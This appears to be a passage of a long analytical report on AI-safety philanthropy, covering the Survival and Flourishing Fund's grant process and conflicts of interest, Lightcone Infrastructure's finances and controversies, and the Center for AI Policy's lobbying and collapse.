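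Recommenders can now object to a grant publicly. Under the original rule for the 2021 round, a single objection kept a grant off the published list, though the group still got the money. The Recommenders realized that anyone who didn't object would appear to endorse the grant, and they unanimously gave up this power. SFF now prints an asterisk beside grants that a Recommender wants to disown. In 2025, at least two Recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company. The asterisk doesn't reduce the grant, but it can help critics decide which grants to examine first.

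### What outsiders can see

SFF's public grant tables list each legal recipient and, since 2024, show how much each track contributed. They don't include reasons for the grants, and the stated purpose is usually "general support", so an outsider can see that the Freedom Track's Recommenders favored a group but not what they hoped it would do.

Recommenders can fill in some of the gaps, because SFF lets them publish their own estimates if they respect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues. Mowshowitz wrote a long, critical account of the 2021 round. He reported that several applicants had received six- or seven-figure grants with remarkably little investigation. Usually one person spent a few hours checking, and first impressions or earlier funding often decided the outcome.

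Other donors can also use SFF's work without following Tallinn. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists additional grants for them to consider, beyond the level he was funding. Matching pledges give those donors more influence. A group chooses the rate at which Tallinn will match outside gifts, from 25 cents to $4 per dollar. FAR AI chose the lowest rate for a pledge of $719,000, so it had to raise about $2.9 million elsewhere to collect the full amount. Groups that opted for matching got a boost in the calculation because the software counted the outside money as part of the grant's effect.

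SFF changes its Recommenders regularly, which limits how long any one person can favor the same groups. In 2021 Tallinn used a partly random method to choose them, aiming for varied opinions and a mix of old and new members, but he picked the list of candidates himself. Some Recommenders also return. Of the nine SFF named in 2025, three had served in 2024: Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman.

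All three sat on the specialized panels, where one person can have a lot of influence. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million in 2025. Its three members, Mowshowitz, Watson and one anonymous person, directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the round. The Fairness Track, with the same expected budget, directed $1.8 million. Tallinn sets how much goes through each Recommender, so his choices probably account for much of this difference.

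### Recusal

Most people who know enough about AI safety to judge applicants also know the applicants, and some work for them. SFF manages this through recusal, which means that a person with a conflict of interest sits out the decision. In 2021 Recommenders declared their conflicts before the first meeting and then voted on each one. A recused Recommender could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise discuss it or give it money.

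The rule required Mowshowitz to sit out decisions on Lightcone Infrastructure, and he believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. Its head, Oliver Habryka, was also a Recommender in that round. Lightcone still received $880,000, including $500,000 from a donor other than Tallinn, because the rest of the panel can still give when one member is recused.

In a similar case in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were both Recommenders on the main panel. In the same round, SFF offered MIRI a matching pledge of $1,607,000. A year earlier, when SFF listed neither man as a Recommender, MIRI had received $54,000.

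The breakdown by track suggests that they did not direct the money themselves. The Freedom Track, to which neither belonged, supplied $1,561,000, or 97%. The main panel supplied $46,000, which could have come from its other four members, and the simulated average supplied nothing. SFF's announcement does not list who sat out which decisions, so outsiders have to infer this from the totals. The Freedom Track had more than four times as much money as in 2024, which explains some of the increase. MIRI also had to raise matching money from other donors.

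Recusal also leaves some subtler influence in place. The Freedom Track Recommenders could fund MIRI on its merits, but its leaders were their colleagues for the round, so they might have found it awkward to reject. The turn-taking can also help a conflicted Recommender's group. Suppose Ann works for the Campaign and has to sit out decisions about it, while Ben now gives the Institute a 4 and the Campaign a 3.9. If Ann spends her $50,000 on the Institute, Ben soon finds further funding for it less valuable and gives the Campaign about $37,000, compared with about $13,000 if she had funded a third group. There is no evidence that anyone has exploited this, and Mowshowitz thought the Recommenders in his round were trying hard not to be strategic.

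SFF's advisers and Speculators can also have conflicts of interest. Critch is BERI's volunteer president, and the 2026 main round recommended a combined $549,000 for BERI from Tallinn and Moskovitz. The Speculators include Habryka, Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. SFF expects Speculators to tell each other about their decisions. If a Speculator is also a Recommender, SFF ignores that person's curves when valuing their speculation grants. This second rule keeps people from inflating the value of their own grants, but it would not stop a Speculator from favoring a friend's organization.

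Tallinn has a larger conflict of interest. He led the first major investment round in the AI company Anthropic in 2021, which gave him a financial stake in the company, and several SFF grantees do work that concerns its products and regulation. A recusal rule for Recommenders does not apply to Tallinn as the funder.

### The Initiative Committee and anonymity

In 2024 SFF added a second, much simpler way to give money. Its Initiative Committee takes no applications and instead approaches people it wants to support. Tallinn, Critch and another adviser, Eric Rogstad, discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each one. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page lists 28 gifts and grants for 2024. The largest, $4 million, went to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Together they were worth about $16.6 million, not far below the $19.86 million from that year's main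 S-process round.

One of the 28 was a $200,000 "unconditional gift" to Mowshowitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that he was a Freedom Track Recommender that year. Recusal could not have prevented this, since it applies when a Recommender evaluates an applicant, and the committee chose Mowshowitz without an application. Nothing SFF has published connects the gift to his evaluations, and he had criticized the S-process freely in the past. Still, Recommenders are supposed to give Tallinn an independent opinion, and someone who has received $200,000 of his money, or hopes to, has a reason to agree with him.

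Outsiders can raise this concern only because SFF listed the gift and Mowshowitz allowed it to publish his name. Half of the twelve Recommenders in 2024 stayed anonymous, as did three of the twelve in 2025. Outsiders cannot check whether any of the anonymous ones worked for a grantee or received a gift from the committee. They also cannot tell whether the committee's voters, who might restrain Tallinn, are experts he barely knows or people who depend on his grants.

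Anonymity protects Recommenders, who may have to reject friends or call a well-liked organization useless, which could hurt them later in a small field. Some good candidates would probably refuse to serve without it. But SFF could disclose most of what matters without identifying anyone. For each grant, it could state how many Recommenders sat out and whether any of the anonymous evaluators or voters had received money from Tallinn.

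## Lightcone Infrastructure and the rationalist community

Lightcone Infrastructure is the clearest example of a group that lost the support of a multi-cause foundation but kept that of a concentrated donor, Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn lent it the money for a conference venue, helped it settle a lawsuit and continued giving after bad publicity. Even so, Lightcone nearly ran out of money twice.

### What Lightcone does

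Habryka runs Lightcone from Berkeley, California, with a core team of about seven people. Their oldest project is LessWrong, the website at the center of the rationalist community, which they revived after years of decline. They also run the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Their venue, Lighthaven, is a former hotel that hosts conferences and training programs, mostly for outside organizations.

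In 2025 Lightcone also built websites for other groups' work on AI, including AI 2027, a scenario describing the rapid arrival of AI more capable than humans, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from MIRI. Lightcone reported in December 2025 that AI 2027 had drawn more than 9 million views and that the US vice president had read it.

The value of Lightcone's work is hard to measure because the organization mostly helps other people write and meet. If LessWrong closed, some of its authors would publish the same essays on their own blogs, but nobody knows how many.

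Lightcone's openness also makes it a liability for some funders. Anyone can join the discussion on LessWrong, and almost any group can rent Lighthaven, so a funder can end up linked to people it would never support. One client has also distanced itself from Lightcone. In October 2025 Lightcone built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report urging the Democratic Party to moderate its positions. When Lightcone later described the job, the report's team asked it to add a disclaimer that the contract implied no support for Lightcone's other activities or philosophical views.

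### Evidence of impact

The best evidence comes from two Open Philanthropy surveys, which Lightcone Infrastructure's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* summarized in late 2024. Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people in 2020 and 350 in 2023, all doing promising work on catastrophic risks, what had helped them get into the field or do better work. In 2020 it weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, then compared each organization's total with its spending. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $88 for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. Only SPARC, a program run mostly by volunteers, cost less per point than LessWrong.

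For 2023, Habryka divided each group's mentions by its budget and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. He called the calculation an abuse of numbers. Rounding alone could account for Lightcone's lead. Open Philanthropy rounded its counts to the nearest five, so the 40 mentions of LessWrong and 15 of Lightcone's other work could add up to as few as 51, which would lower Lightcone's figure to 6.3.

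In a comment that Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted, Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone at Open Philanthropy, said the method broadly made sense but had two weaknesses. First, the surveys reached people who had ended up doing promising work, so they largely missed anyone LessWrong had misled or put off. Second, they measured what past spending had achieved, and more money might add little to a website whose users write most of the content. Rose guessed that returns diminish three to ten times more steeply for LessWrong than for many other grantees, but called the number "very made-up". LessWrong's lead over 80,000 Hours in 2020 was only about twofold, so a correction of that size could reverse the ranking for a new donation. Rose still considered Lightcone a reasonable choice for donors who shared its goals.

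The surveys' omission of harms matters because Habryka himself wrote in the 2024 appeal that the negative effects of his wider social circle were probably about as big as the positive ones, and that he did not know which were bigger. He claimed that Lightcone had increased the good and reduced the harm, but the surveys offer evidence only about the good.

They also don't cover Lighthaven, which opened too late to affect the answers. Lightcone estimates the venue's value from what clients will pay. It asks some clients for the most they would pay, estimates the extra cost of hosting them, and charges the midpoint. On average, the maximum was about twice the cost. If an event costs $100,000 to host and the client would pay up to $200,000, the fee is $150,000, and the event is worth a third more to the client than the fee. Applying that ratio to all of Lighthaven's $3.1 million in event revenue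 for 2025 gives a value of $4.1 million, compared with expenses of $3.6 million.

This is a better test than a survey because clients have to spend money, but some of them are spending donors' money. The largest client, MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, supplied about $1.2 million of the venue's 2025 revenue and received $289,000 from SFF that year. Its willingness to pay partly reflects its funders' belief in the field, so it isn't independent evidence that the field does good. MATS is also moving to its own building.

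Habryka's estimates for AI 2027 are much less certain. He calculated that buying the site's 10 million page views through advertising would have cost $20 million, but that showing ads on the site would have earned only $20,000. He also noted that people spent 745,000 hours on the site in 2025, more than the 579,000 hours that 80,000 Hours had reported for its own material. He reasoned that anyone who thought 80,000 Hours was worth its $15 million budget should value AI 2027 at $15 million too. He gave Lightcone 30% of the credit, or $4.5 million, more than twice what it needed for a year. The scenario's writers put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, which would be worth $2.25 million and barely cover that year.

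A funder can't tell from these figures whether AI 2027 led to better decisions. Habryka guessed that its effect was good but said this was far from obvious, and he considered its timelines too short. One supporter, who had given $10,000, worried that powerful people might take AI risk less seriously if they associated it with "nerdy weirdos" instead of eminent professors. If so, Lightcone's publicity could hurt other AI safety groups.

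The surveys are good evidence that LessWrong helped people who now work on AI safety, but they don't establish what a funder needs to know, which is whether Lightcone is the best use of an additional dollar.

### Where the money came from

Lightcone's three main funders in 2022 were Open Philanthropy, SFF and the FTX Future Fund, a grant program of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Open Philanthropy gave about $4.5 million that year. In 2023 it recommended another $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The remaining $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

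Open Philanthropy had therefore begun to withdraw funding from part of Lightcone's work before Good Ventures announced its wider withdrawal in June 2024. That wider withdrawal ended the rest of the funding. Rose said Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to continue that funding or how much to give, so Lightcone might have lost some of it anyway.

Tallinn supported the most expensive project by lending Lightcone about $20 million in 2022. Lightcone used $16.5 million to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, and put the rest toward a renovation that cost about $6 million. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a forum discussion, Lightcone's staff wrote that they owed him "~$16MM-or-a-hotel" for the purchase, and that the construction loan was part of the same transaction. According to a June 2026 LessWrong post quoted by the forum user CinnasVerses,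 the whole mortgage was $20 million at 5% interest, which comes to $1 million a year.

Tallinn risked less by lending the money than he would have by granting it, because Lightcone could sell the hotel to repay him. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had paid for Wytham Abbey with grants. Lightcone took on most of the financial risk of the hotel. FTX had encouraged it to expand aggressively, and Habryka originally expected donors to cover a shortfall of $1 million a year.

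SFF also made regular grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists in its public table.

| SFF round | Recommended for LessWrong or Lightcone |
|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | $260,000 |
| 2020, first half | $430,000 |
| 2021, first half | $1,055,000 |
| 2021, second half | $880,000 |
| 2022, second half | $1,000,000 |
| 2023, first half | $1,733,000 |
| 2023, second half | $410,000 |
| 2024 | $513,500 |
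| 2025 | $661,000, plus a matching pledge of $650,000 |

Nearly all of this was Tallinn's money. Another donor gave $500,000 in 2021, and Jed McCaleb gave $30,000 in 2020. The table leaves out grants to independent projects that use Lightcone as their legal host. SFF's support dropped by about three-quarters between 2023 and 2024, just as Lightcone was losing Open Philanthropy's funding.

### The FTX claim

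After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the team handling its bankruptcy tried to recover money for its creditors. In May 2024 it sued Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, the charity that had housed Lightcone, according to PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The suit alleged fraudulent transfers, a claim that can succeed even against a charity that knew nothing about any fraud, because an insolvent company cannot freely give away money it owes to others.

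The FTX estate wanted almost $5 million. It alleged that $1 million of this was a loan that had gone toward the hotel deposit and that Lightcone never repaid. Habryka denied that FTX money had paid for the hotel.

The two sides settled. Lightcone Infrastructure said it gave up about half of what it had received from FTX and spent another 15% on legal fees. Habryka wrote that the case had also taken most of his energy for a year.

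SFF's parent company and Tallinn provided $1.7 million for the settlement. This appears to be the $1.72 million grant to Lightcone in SFF's table for 2024, but the table gives its purpose only as "general support". Someone who read only the table would assume that the money was for Lightcone's own work.

Most of the settlement money was an advance. Tallinn planned to pay only half of SFF's future recommendations for Lightcone until he had withheld $1.29 million, which would leave a net gift of about $430,000. As a result, Lightcone could collect only half of the $650,000 listed in the table for the 2025 matching pledge. It had applied for 25 cents per dollar on up to $2.6 million.

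The 2024 grant may already reflect the deduction. SFF usually rounds grants to the nearest thousand dollars, so $513,500 suggests that its evaluators recommended $1,027,000 and Lightcone got half. If so, the FTX debt explains about a third of the drop from 2023, and the evaluators thought better of Lightcone than the published figure implies.

### The Manifest conference

In June 2024 Lighthaven hosted Manifest, a conference about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. Soon afterwards the Guardian published an article headlined "Sam Bankman-Fried funded a group with racist ties", referring to FTX's founder. The article discussed the lawsuit against Lightcone and criticized Manifest's guests, several of whom had been accused of racism. One guest had written an academic paper called *Defending Eugenics*.

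Manifest's organizers replied that they had invited some of these guests for their experience with prediction markets, and had invited none of them to speak about race and IQ. Habryka said that Lighthaven rented space to almost anyone who paid enough, and that he did not endorse every client. He said he might well rent to teams building more powerful AI, though he condemned their work more than almost anyone else's. He also listed factual errors in the article, and the newspaper corrected some of them.

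Quillette (2024) defended the conference and called the Guardian's reporting shabby. But *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, by an attendee who also considered the Guardian article flawed, describes people using coded language to find out who shared their interest in racially inflammatory topics. The newspaper's objection to the guests may be justified even if it was wrong about the hotel's finances.

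Habryka's defense that he was only the landlord is not fully convincing. Austin Chen, one of the organizers, said that he thought of Manifest while walking around Lighthaven, and that Habryka was enthusiastic and helped a beginner team plan it. Habryka also said he would be willing to subsidize the event. Later in 2024, Lightcone quoted Chen's praise in its appeal to donors. If Lightcone wants credit for the events it helps create, funders can reasonably hold it partly responsible for the guests.

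Open Philanthropy made its exit grant a year before Manifest, so Manifest cannot explain it. But Manifest is the kind of incident Moskovitz said he wanted to avoid when he worried about paying for a platform for people he loathed. Tallinn was just as exposed, because the lawsuit identified his company as the hotel's lender and the Guardian repeated this. SFF still recommended $661,000 and a matching pledge for Lightcone the following year.

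### Two appeals for money

By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next twelve months. Of that, $2 million was two years' interest on the hotel, because Lightcone had negotiated a delay in the 2024 payment. Habryka estimated that two-thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding was gone and that another sixth would go toward the FTX debt.

Individual donors filled part of the gap. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had each given $1 million in 2023, and the 2024 appeal raised just over $2 million. It opened with a $150,000 gift, and some readers gave as little as $10. Further money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a smaller grantmaker, covered the late interest payment in mid-2025.

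A year later, Lightcone had less than a month's money left. It needed $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down and start selling Lighthaven if he could not raise $1.4 million. He did not expect another grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund, because he thought its new leaders would be more worried about reputation. Scott Alexander, a popular rationalist writer, promoted the appeal in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations through its main online platform, slightly more than the $1.4 million needed to avoid closure. That figure excludes any gifts made by other routes.

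Asking the public for money also exposed Lightcone to more scrutiny than SFF's process does. Lightcone published almost 15,000 words about its work and spending, including a recommendation against donating. Mikhail Samin, who wrote the recommendation, accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals and argued that running LessWrong should cost far less. Another commenter had suggested halving salaries, which averaged about $230,000. A donor who had given $100,000 the year before said publicly that he would not give again because he was unenthusiastic about most of the new projects and thought it unwise to work for political allies who would not mention Lightcone's name.

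These donors can refuse to give, so Lightcone has to take their criticism seriously. But many of them use LessWrong or Lighthaven and said they were giving out of gratitude. They are good judges of whether Lightcone serves its community, but they are less likely to notice harm to people outside it.

### What Tallinn's support achieved

Tallinn financed a venue that few other donors would have supported, and he provided money for the FTX settlement when Lightcone could hardly have paid it alone. But SFF's regular grants did not replace the funding Lightcone lost. They averaged less than $600,000 a year in 2024 and 2025, before matching, while Open Philanthropy's last award was worth about $1.5 million a year. Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, though the end of the hotel renovation probably explains part of that.

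Lightcone's close ties to the community are one reason SFF did not give it more. About half of SFF's Recommenders have typically had to sit out decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends with its staff. These recusals protect Tallinn from favoritism, but they can also make it hard for a group at the center of a small community to get money from the donor most willing to support it.

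Lightcone also became more dependent on Tallinn, who was its mortgage lender, funded its SFF grants and was owed the FTX advance. It paid $2 million in interest for 2024 and 2025 and received about $1.2 million in regular SFF grants. If Tallinn still holds the mortgage, Lightcone paid him more than it received in those grants, although the settlement money more than made up the difference.

The hotel loan caused part of the shortfall. Lighthaven needed about $400,000 in donations in 2025, but would have had a surplus of about $600,000 without that year's interest. Tallinn took a risk on an unusual project, which gave Lightcone the venue but also left it with a fixed bill that it had to ask other people to help pay. Lightcone became less reliant on him in SFF's 2026 round, when SFF recommended $178,000 and a matching pledge of $493,000 from Tallinn, and $3,011,000 from Moskovitz.

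## The Center for AI Policy and other groups that lobby lawmakers

Any foundation could legally have paid for Lightcone's website and conference venue, but US law limits how much foundations and charities can spend on lobbying, and they hold much of the money for AI safety. A rich person who gives directly has far more freedom to fund lobbying, so part of Tallinn's freedom comes from the law and has little to do with his reputation.

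### What the law allows

In US tax law, lobbying mostly means urging legislators or the public to support or oppose particular legislation. A report that fairly sets out the evidence generally doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion, unless it tells readers to contact their representatives. A policy institute can therefore do a lot of work that doesn't count toward any limit on lobbying.

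| Who spends the money | Lobbying | Backing candidates | Tax deduction for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Effectively none | None | Yes |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | A limited amount | None | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | No limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, but not as its main activity | No |
| Individual | No limit | Yes, for citizens and permanent residents | Does not apply |

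A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a 20% tax on the amount, and a much larger one if it does not correct the mistake. But it can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the money for lobbying. It can also fund the non-lobbying part of a project. If a charity plans a $500,000 project that includes $100,000 of lobbying, the foundation can give up to $400,000. It can also pay a 501(c)(4) for charitable work such as research, but it must monitor how the group spends the money.

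Charities can choose a fixed limit, set out in section 501(h) of the tax code, instead of a vague rule against "substantial" lobbying. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends in a year, 15% of the next $500,000 and 10% of the next. For a charity that spends $1.5 million, this gives:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 = $225,000

Only a quarter of that, $56,250, can go toward asking the public to contact legislators. Above $1.5 million the rate drops to 5%, and no charity can spend more than $1 million on lobbying.

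These rules restrict Good Ventures as a foundation, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could personally give to a 501(c)(4), just as Tallinn can. They would lose the tax deduction. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar given, a $1 million gift to a charity costs $650,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million. Money already in a foundation is also hard to redirect.

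### How SFF pays groups that are not charities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a similar problem with its donor-advised fund, which normally pays only charities. SFF's older application form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, asked for 501(c)(3) status.

The alternative is Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the affiliated company, whose main client is Tallinn. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), SFC handles the Initiative Committee's grants and occasionally others. The committee's $1 million grant in 2024 to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would therefore have gone through SFC. SFF has not explained how it pays every 501(c)(4), but the other payments probably go through SFC too.

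SFC's sample award letter, *Grant Funding Award*, says that the money comes from Tallinn and only passes through SFC. The recipient must spend it on the stated purpose and cover any legal claims against Tallinn or SFC that arise from the recipient's operations. The letter leaves a blank for required reports, "if any". These terms protect Tallinn from lawsuits over a grantee's conduct but not from damage to his reputation, since his name is on the letter and in SFF's public table.

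### What the Center for AI Policy did

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in Washington that asked Congress for binding safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, joined to write legislation and later became executive director.

CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. It would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would have checked the audits and could have blocked a system's release if it found them inadequate. The bill also covered:

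- **Liability:** groups of people could sue over an AI disaster that caused them at least $1 billion in tangible damage.
- **Hardware:** the largest data centers would have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would have to report large sales of AI chips.
- **Emergencies:** the government could act immediately against a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

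CAIP published the first version of its bill in April 2024. A year later, it revised the bill to appeal to Republicans by relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. CAIP wanted the government to be able to pause AI development, which would require knowing who owned the chips. It did not ask for a pause, because congressional staff responded to that idea with "blank stares".

In less than two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices and endorsed about a dozen bills. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, including edits that gave a safety office more power or protected its officials' funding. None of those bills passed, in what he called a historically unproductive Congress. He would not name the offices, because doing so would break Washington's rules of discretion. This discretion was probably necessary for the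 work, but it meant donors could not check CAIP's best evidence of influence. One former employee later wrote that nobody really knew how much impact the group had had.

### How the money ran out

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour call. He also recalled that it took about 80 hours to hire someone but only about one hour to raise the money for their salary. SFF recommended a $288,000 grant to CAIP that year. By January 2025, CAIP had grown to ten people and needed at least $1.6 million a year, so the SFF grant would have covered about two months at that size.

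Then CAIP's income fell by more than half. It sought funding without success from Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (a smaller grantmaker), Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. In May 2025, with about $150,000 left, Green-Lowe appealed to the public. He also hoped for grants from SFF and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety funder. But SFF had announced that it would limit its funding for 501(c)(4) groups, and he did not expect any money from it before September. CAIP stopped operating in June.

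CAIP closed before the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could have paid it, so Tallinn didn't clearly abandon the group. SFF says its rounds take six to eight months. A donor willing to fund a controversial group helps little if the group runs out of money before the evaluators decide. SFF created speculation grants partly for this reason, but its table shows no 2025 grant of any kind to CAIP.

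### Green-Lowe's case against the funders

Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's failure was part of a wider pattern. He estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate working on US AI policy, and he wanted that ratio reversed. He wrote that researchers had already produced plenty of good ideas, but hardly anyone was turning them into bills and persuading legislators to vote for them. The former employee put the ratio closer to five to one and guessed that about 2.5% of AI safety money went to direct lobbying, with a likely range of 1% to 15%. That guess was very uncertain because many political grants are private.

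Green-Lowe blamed the people choosing the grants. He looked up the AI safety staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, and counted about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate. He found nobody among them who had made grants at a traditional foundation outside the effective altruism movement. He thought the grantmakers favored research because it was familiar to them.

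He also thought they had few chances to learn from mistakes. A malaria funder can count cases, but an AI policy funder may never find out whether a paper or a meeting reduced the risk of a catastrophe, so he wanted more formal methods. He had spent five years helping about 30 counties award federal money for homelessness services, using published scoring sheets. For example, a housing program could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised. Applicants knew in advance what the funder wanted and saw their scores afterwards.

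By contrast, no AI safety funder told him how many meetings, edited bills or news stories it expected from CAIP for $2 million. He said he might have changed the group's work or turned the money down if he had known.

The homelessness comparison is weaker than Green-Lowe suggests. An apartment is useful whether or not anyone likes the organization that provided it, but 406 meetings may achieve nothing. A scoring sheet that rewarded meetings would have made CAIP look good and encouraged other groups to book more of them. To address this, Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings too, and letting funders overrule the total if they explained why in writing. The written explanation seems more valuable than the score, because a funder would have to state what it believed about a group, and the group could then correct any errors.

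### What the funders replied

Open Philanthropy declined to fund CAIP, telling the group that it respected CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skill. It found CAIP's lobbying record better than expected but still not strong enough. It also said it set an especially high standard for 501(c)(4) groups because heightened sensitivities and worse tax treatment made money for them scarce. The stated reason for the rejection was therefore quality, but the sensitivity of political work had raised the standard.

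Longview said that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors had better options. Macroscopic gave no reason. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that CAIP would make its message about extinction less clear to gain influence, and another, who had worked at CAIP, considered political advocacy unpromising in general. These are objections to the strategy and would apply even if CAIP attracted no hostile press.

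Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy later wrote about strategy more broadly in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He agreed that a lack of political will was the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thought most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. CAIP also did much of its work in private meetings, so his argument counts more against publicity than against lobbying.

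One donor told Green-Lowe that it estimated how much good a law would do and how close a group had come to getting it passed. Green-Lowe thought this should favor CAIP, whose bill was unlikely to pass but would do far more good if it did. If CAIP's bill would do 100 times as much good as a modest one, raising its chances by 0.1 percentage points does as much good as raising the modest bill's chances by 10 points. But nobody can measure a change of 0.1 points, so the comparison depends almost entirely on how much a funder trusts the people involved.

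That trust had suffered. Co-founder Thomas Larsen left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after CAIP launched. Green-Lowe said Larsen had found political change harder than expected and wanted to do other work. Green-Lowe believed funders read too much into the departure. The former employee thought CAIP had also hired too fast, put people in the wrong roles and lacked technical expertise. People who knew the funders had told the employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

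Reputation may still have played a part. A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal said that critics had succeeded in tying advocacy groups to their funders, which raised the risk for any prominent donor. The commenter did not know whether this had affected CAIP.

The list of funders that refused CAIP suggests that concern about reputation was not the main cause. Open Philanthropy had health and animal programs to protect, but MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund did not, and MIRI's position on AI is more radical than CAIP's. Another forum user pointed out that a funder that liked CAIP but found it too political could have quietly recommended the group to bolder donors.

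The funders did not reach their refusals independently, though. Some told Green-Lowe that third parties had told them CAIP was a poor choice. One SFF Recommender admitted mostly deferring to people in Washington. In a small field, one bad opinion can reach every donor, and CAIP never learned enough about the criticism to answer it. A concentrated donor doesn't fix this problem if his evaluators ask the same few people.

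### SFF's other grants for lobbying

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave much more to other groups that try to influence legislation. The AI Policy Institute is best known for its opinion polls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the 501(c)(4) partner of the Center for AI Safety. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, grew out of a youth movement, and the Secure AI Project works mainly on state laws. The amounts below come from SFF's table and include the Initiative Committee's grants.

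| Group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | none | $288,000 | none | none |
| AI Policy Institute | none | $442,000 | $1,635,000 | none |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $420,000 | $2,621,000 | $772,000 | none |
| Encode | none | $50,000 | $516,000 | none |
| Secure AI Project | none | none | $383,000 | none |

The five groups received about $3.4 million in 2024 and $3.3 million in 2025, almost a tenth of the main round in 2025. Not all of this money paid for lobbying. The AI Policy Institute, for example, received its money through a charity, the Hack Foundation, which must obey the limits on lobbying by charities.

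The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that in 2025 the Freedom Track's three Recommenders supplied $504,000 of Encode's $516,000 and $331,000 of the Secure AI Project's $383,000, while the AI Policy Institute and the Action Fund got most of their money from the main panel. The Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 in speculation grants, so the Speculators had valued it more highly than the panel did.

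None of the five groups appears in the 2026 main round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has not explained this, and some of them may not have applied. One possible reason is that the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* requires a nonprofit to have charity status or a host that does, which, read strictly, excludes an independent 501(c)(4). Another is that SFF's managers blocked early grants to advocacy groups, as Habryka claims. Few applications reach the evaluators without an early grant. SFF still supported some advocacy, recommending more than $1 million of Tallinn's money for the protest group PauseAI.

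Public records show little support for these groups from multi-cause funders. The former CAIP employee searched the published grants in 2025 and found only one that Open Philanthropy had recommended to a 501(c)(4) working on AI, a significant Good Ventures grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger and more moderate lobbying group. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety, but the money went to the center's charity. Longview listed no grants to 501(c)(4)s working on AI, though it publishes few of its grants. These funders may still have supported such groups, because a wealthy client can take their advice and give privately. But the records suggest that Tallinn was unusual in supporting this work openly.

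The grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation shows that a multi-cause foundation can support a lobbying group, though the one it chose also works on AI's present harms and employs people with conventional policy experience. CAIP, which talked openly about catastrophe and wanted a regulator with the power to block new systems, was harder to defend.

### What the groups did on particular bills

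CAIP worked mainly on Congress, where almost nothing passed. The other groups had more success in the states.

| Bill | What it would do | Groups involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleic Acid Screening Act (federal) | Fund ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers | CAIP was the only listed endorser | Did not pass |
| SB 1047 (California) | Require safety plans and a shutdown ability for the most expensive AI models | Encode and the Action Fund co-sponsored it | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
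| SB 53 (California) | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Require safety plans and incident reports from large developers | The Secure AI Project worked closely with its authors | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes |

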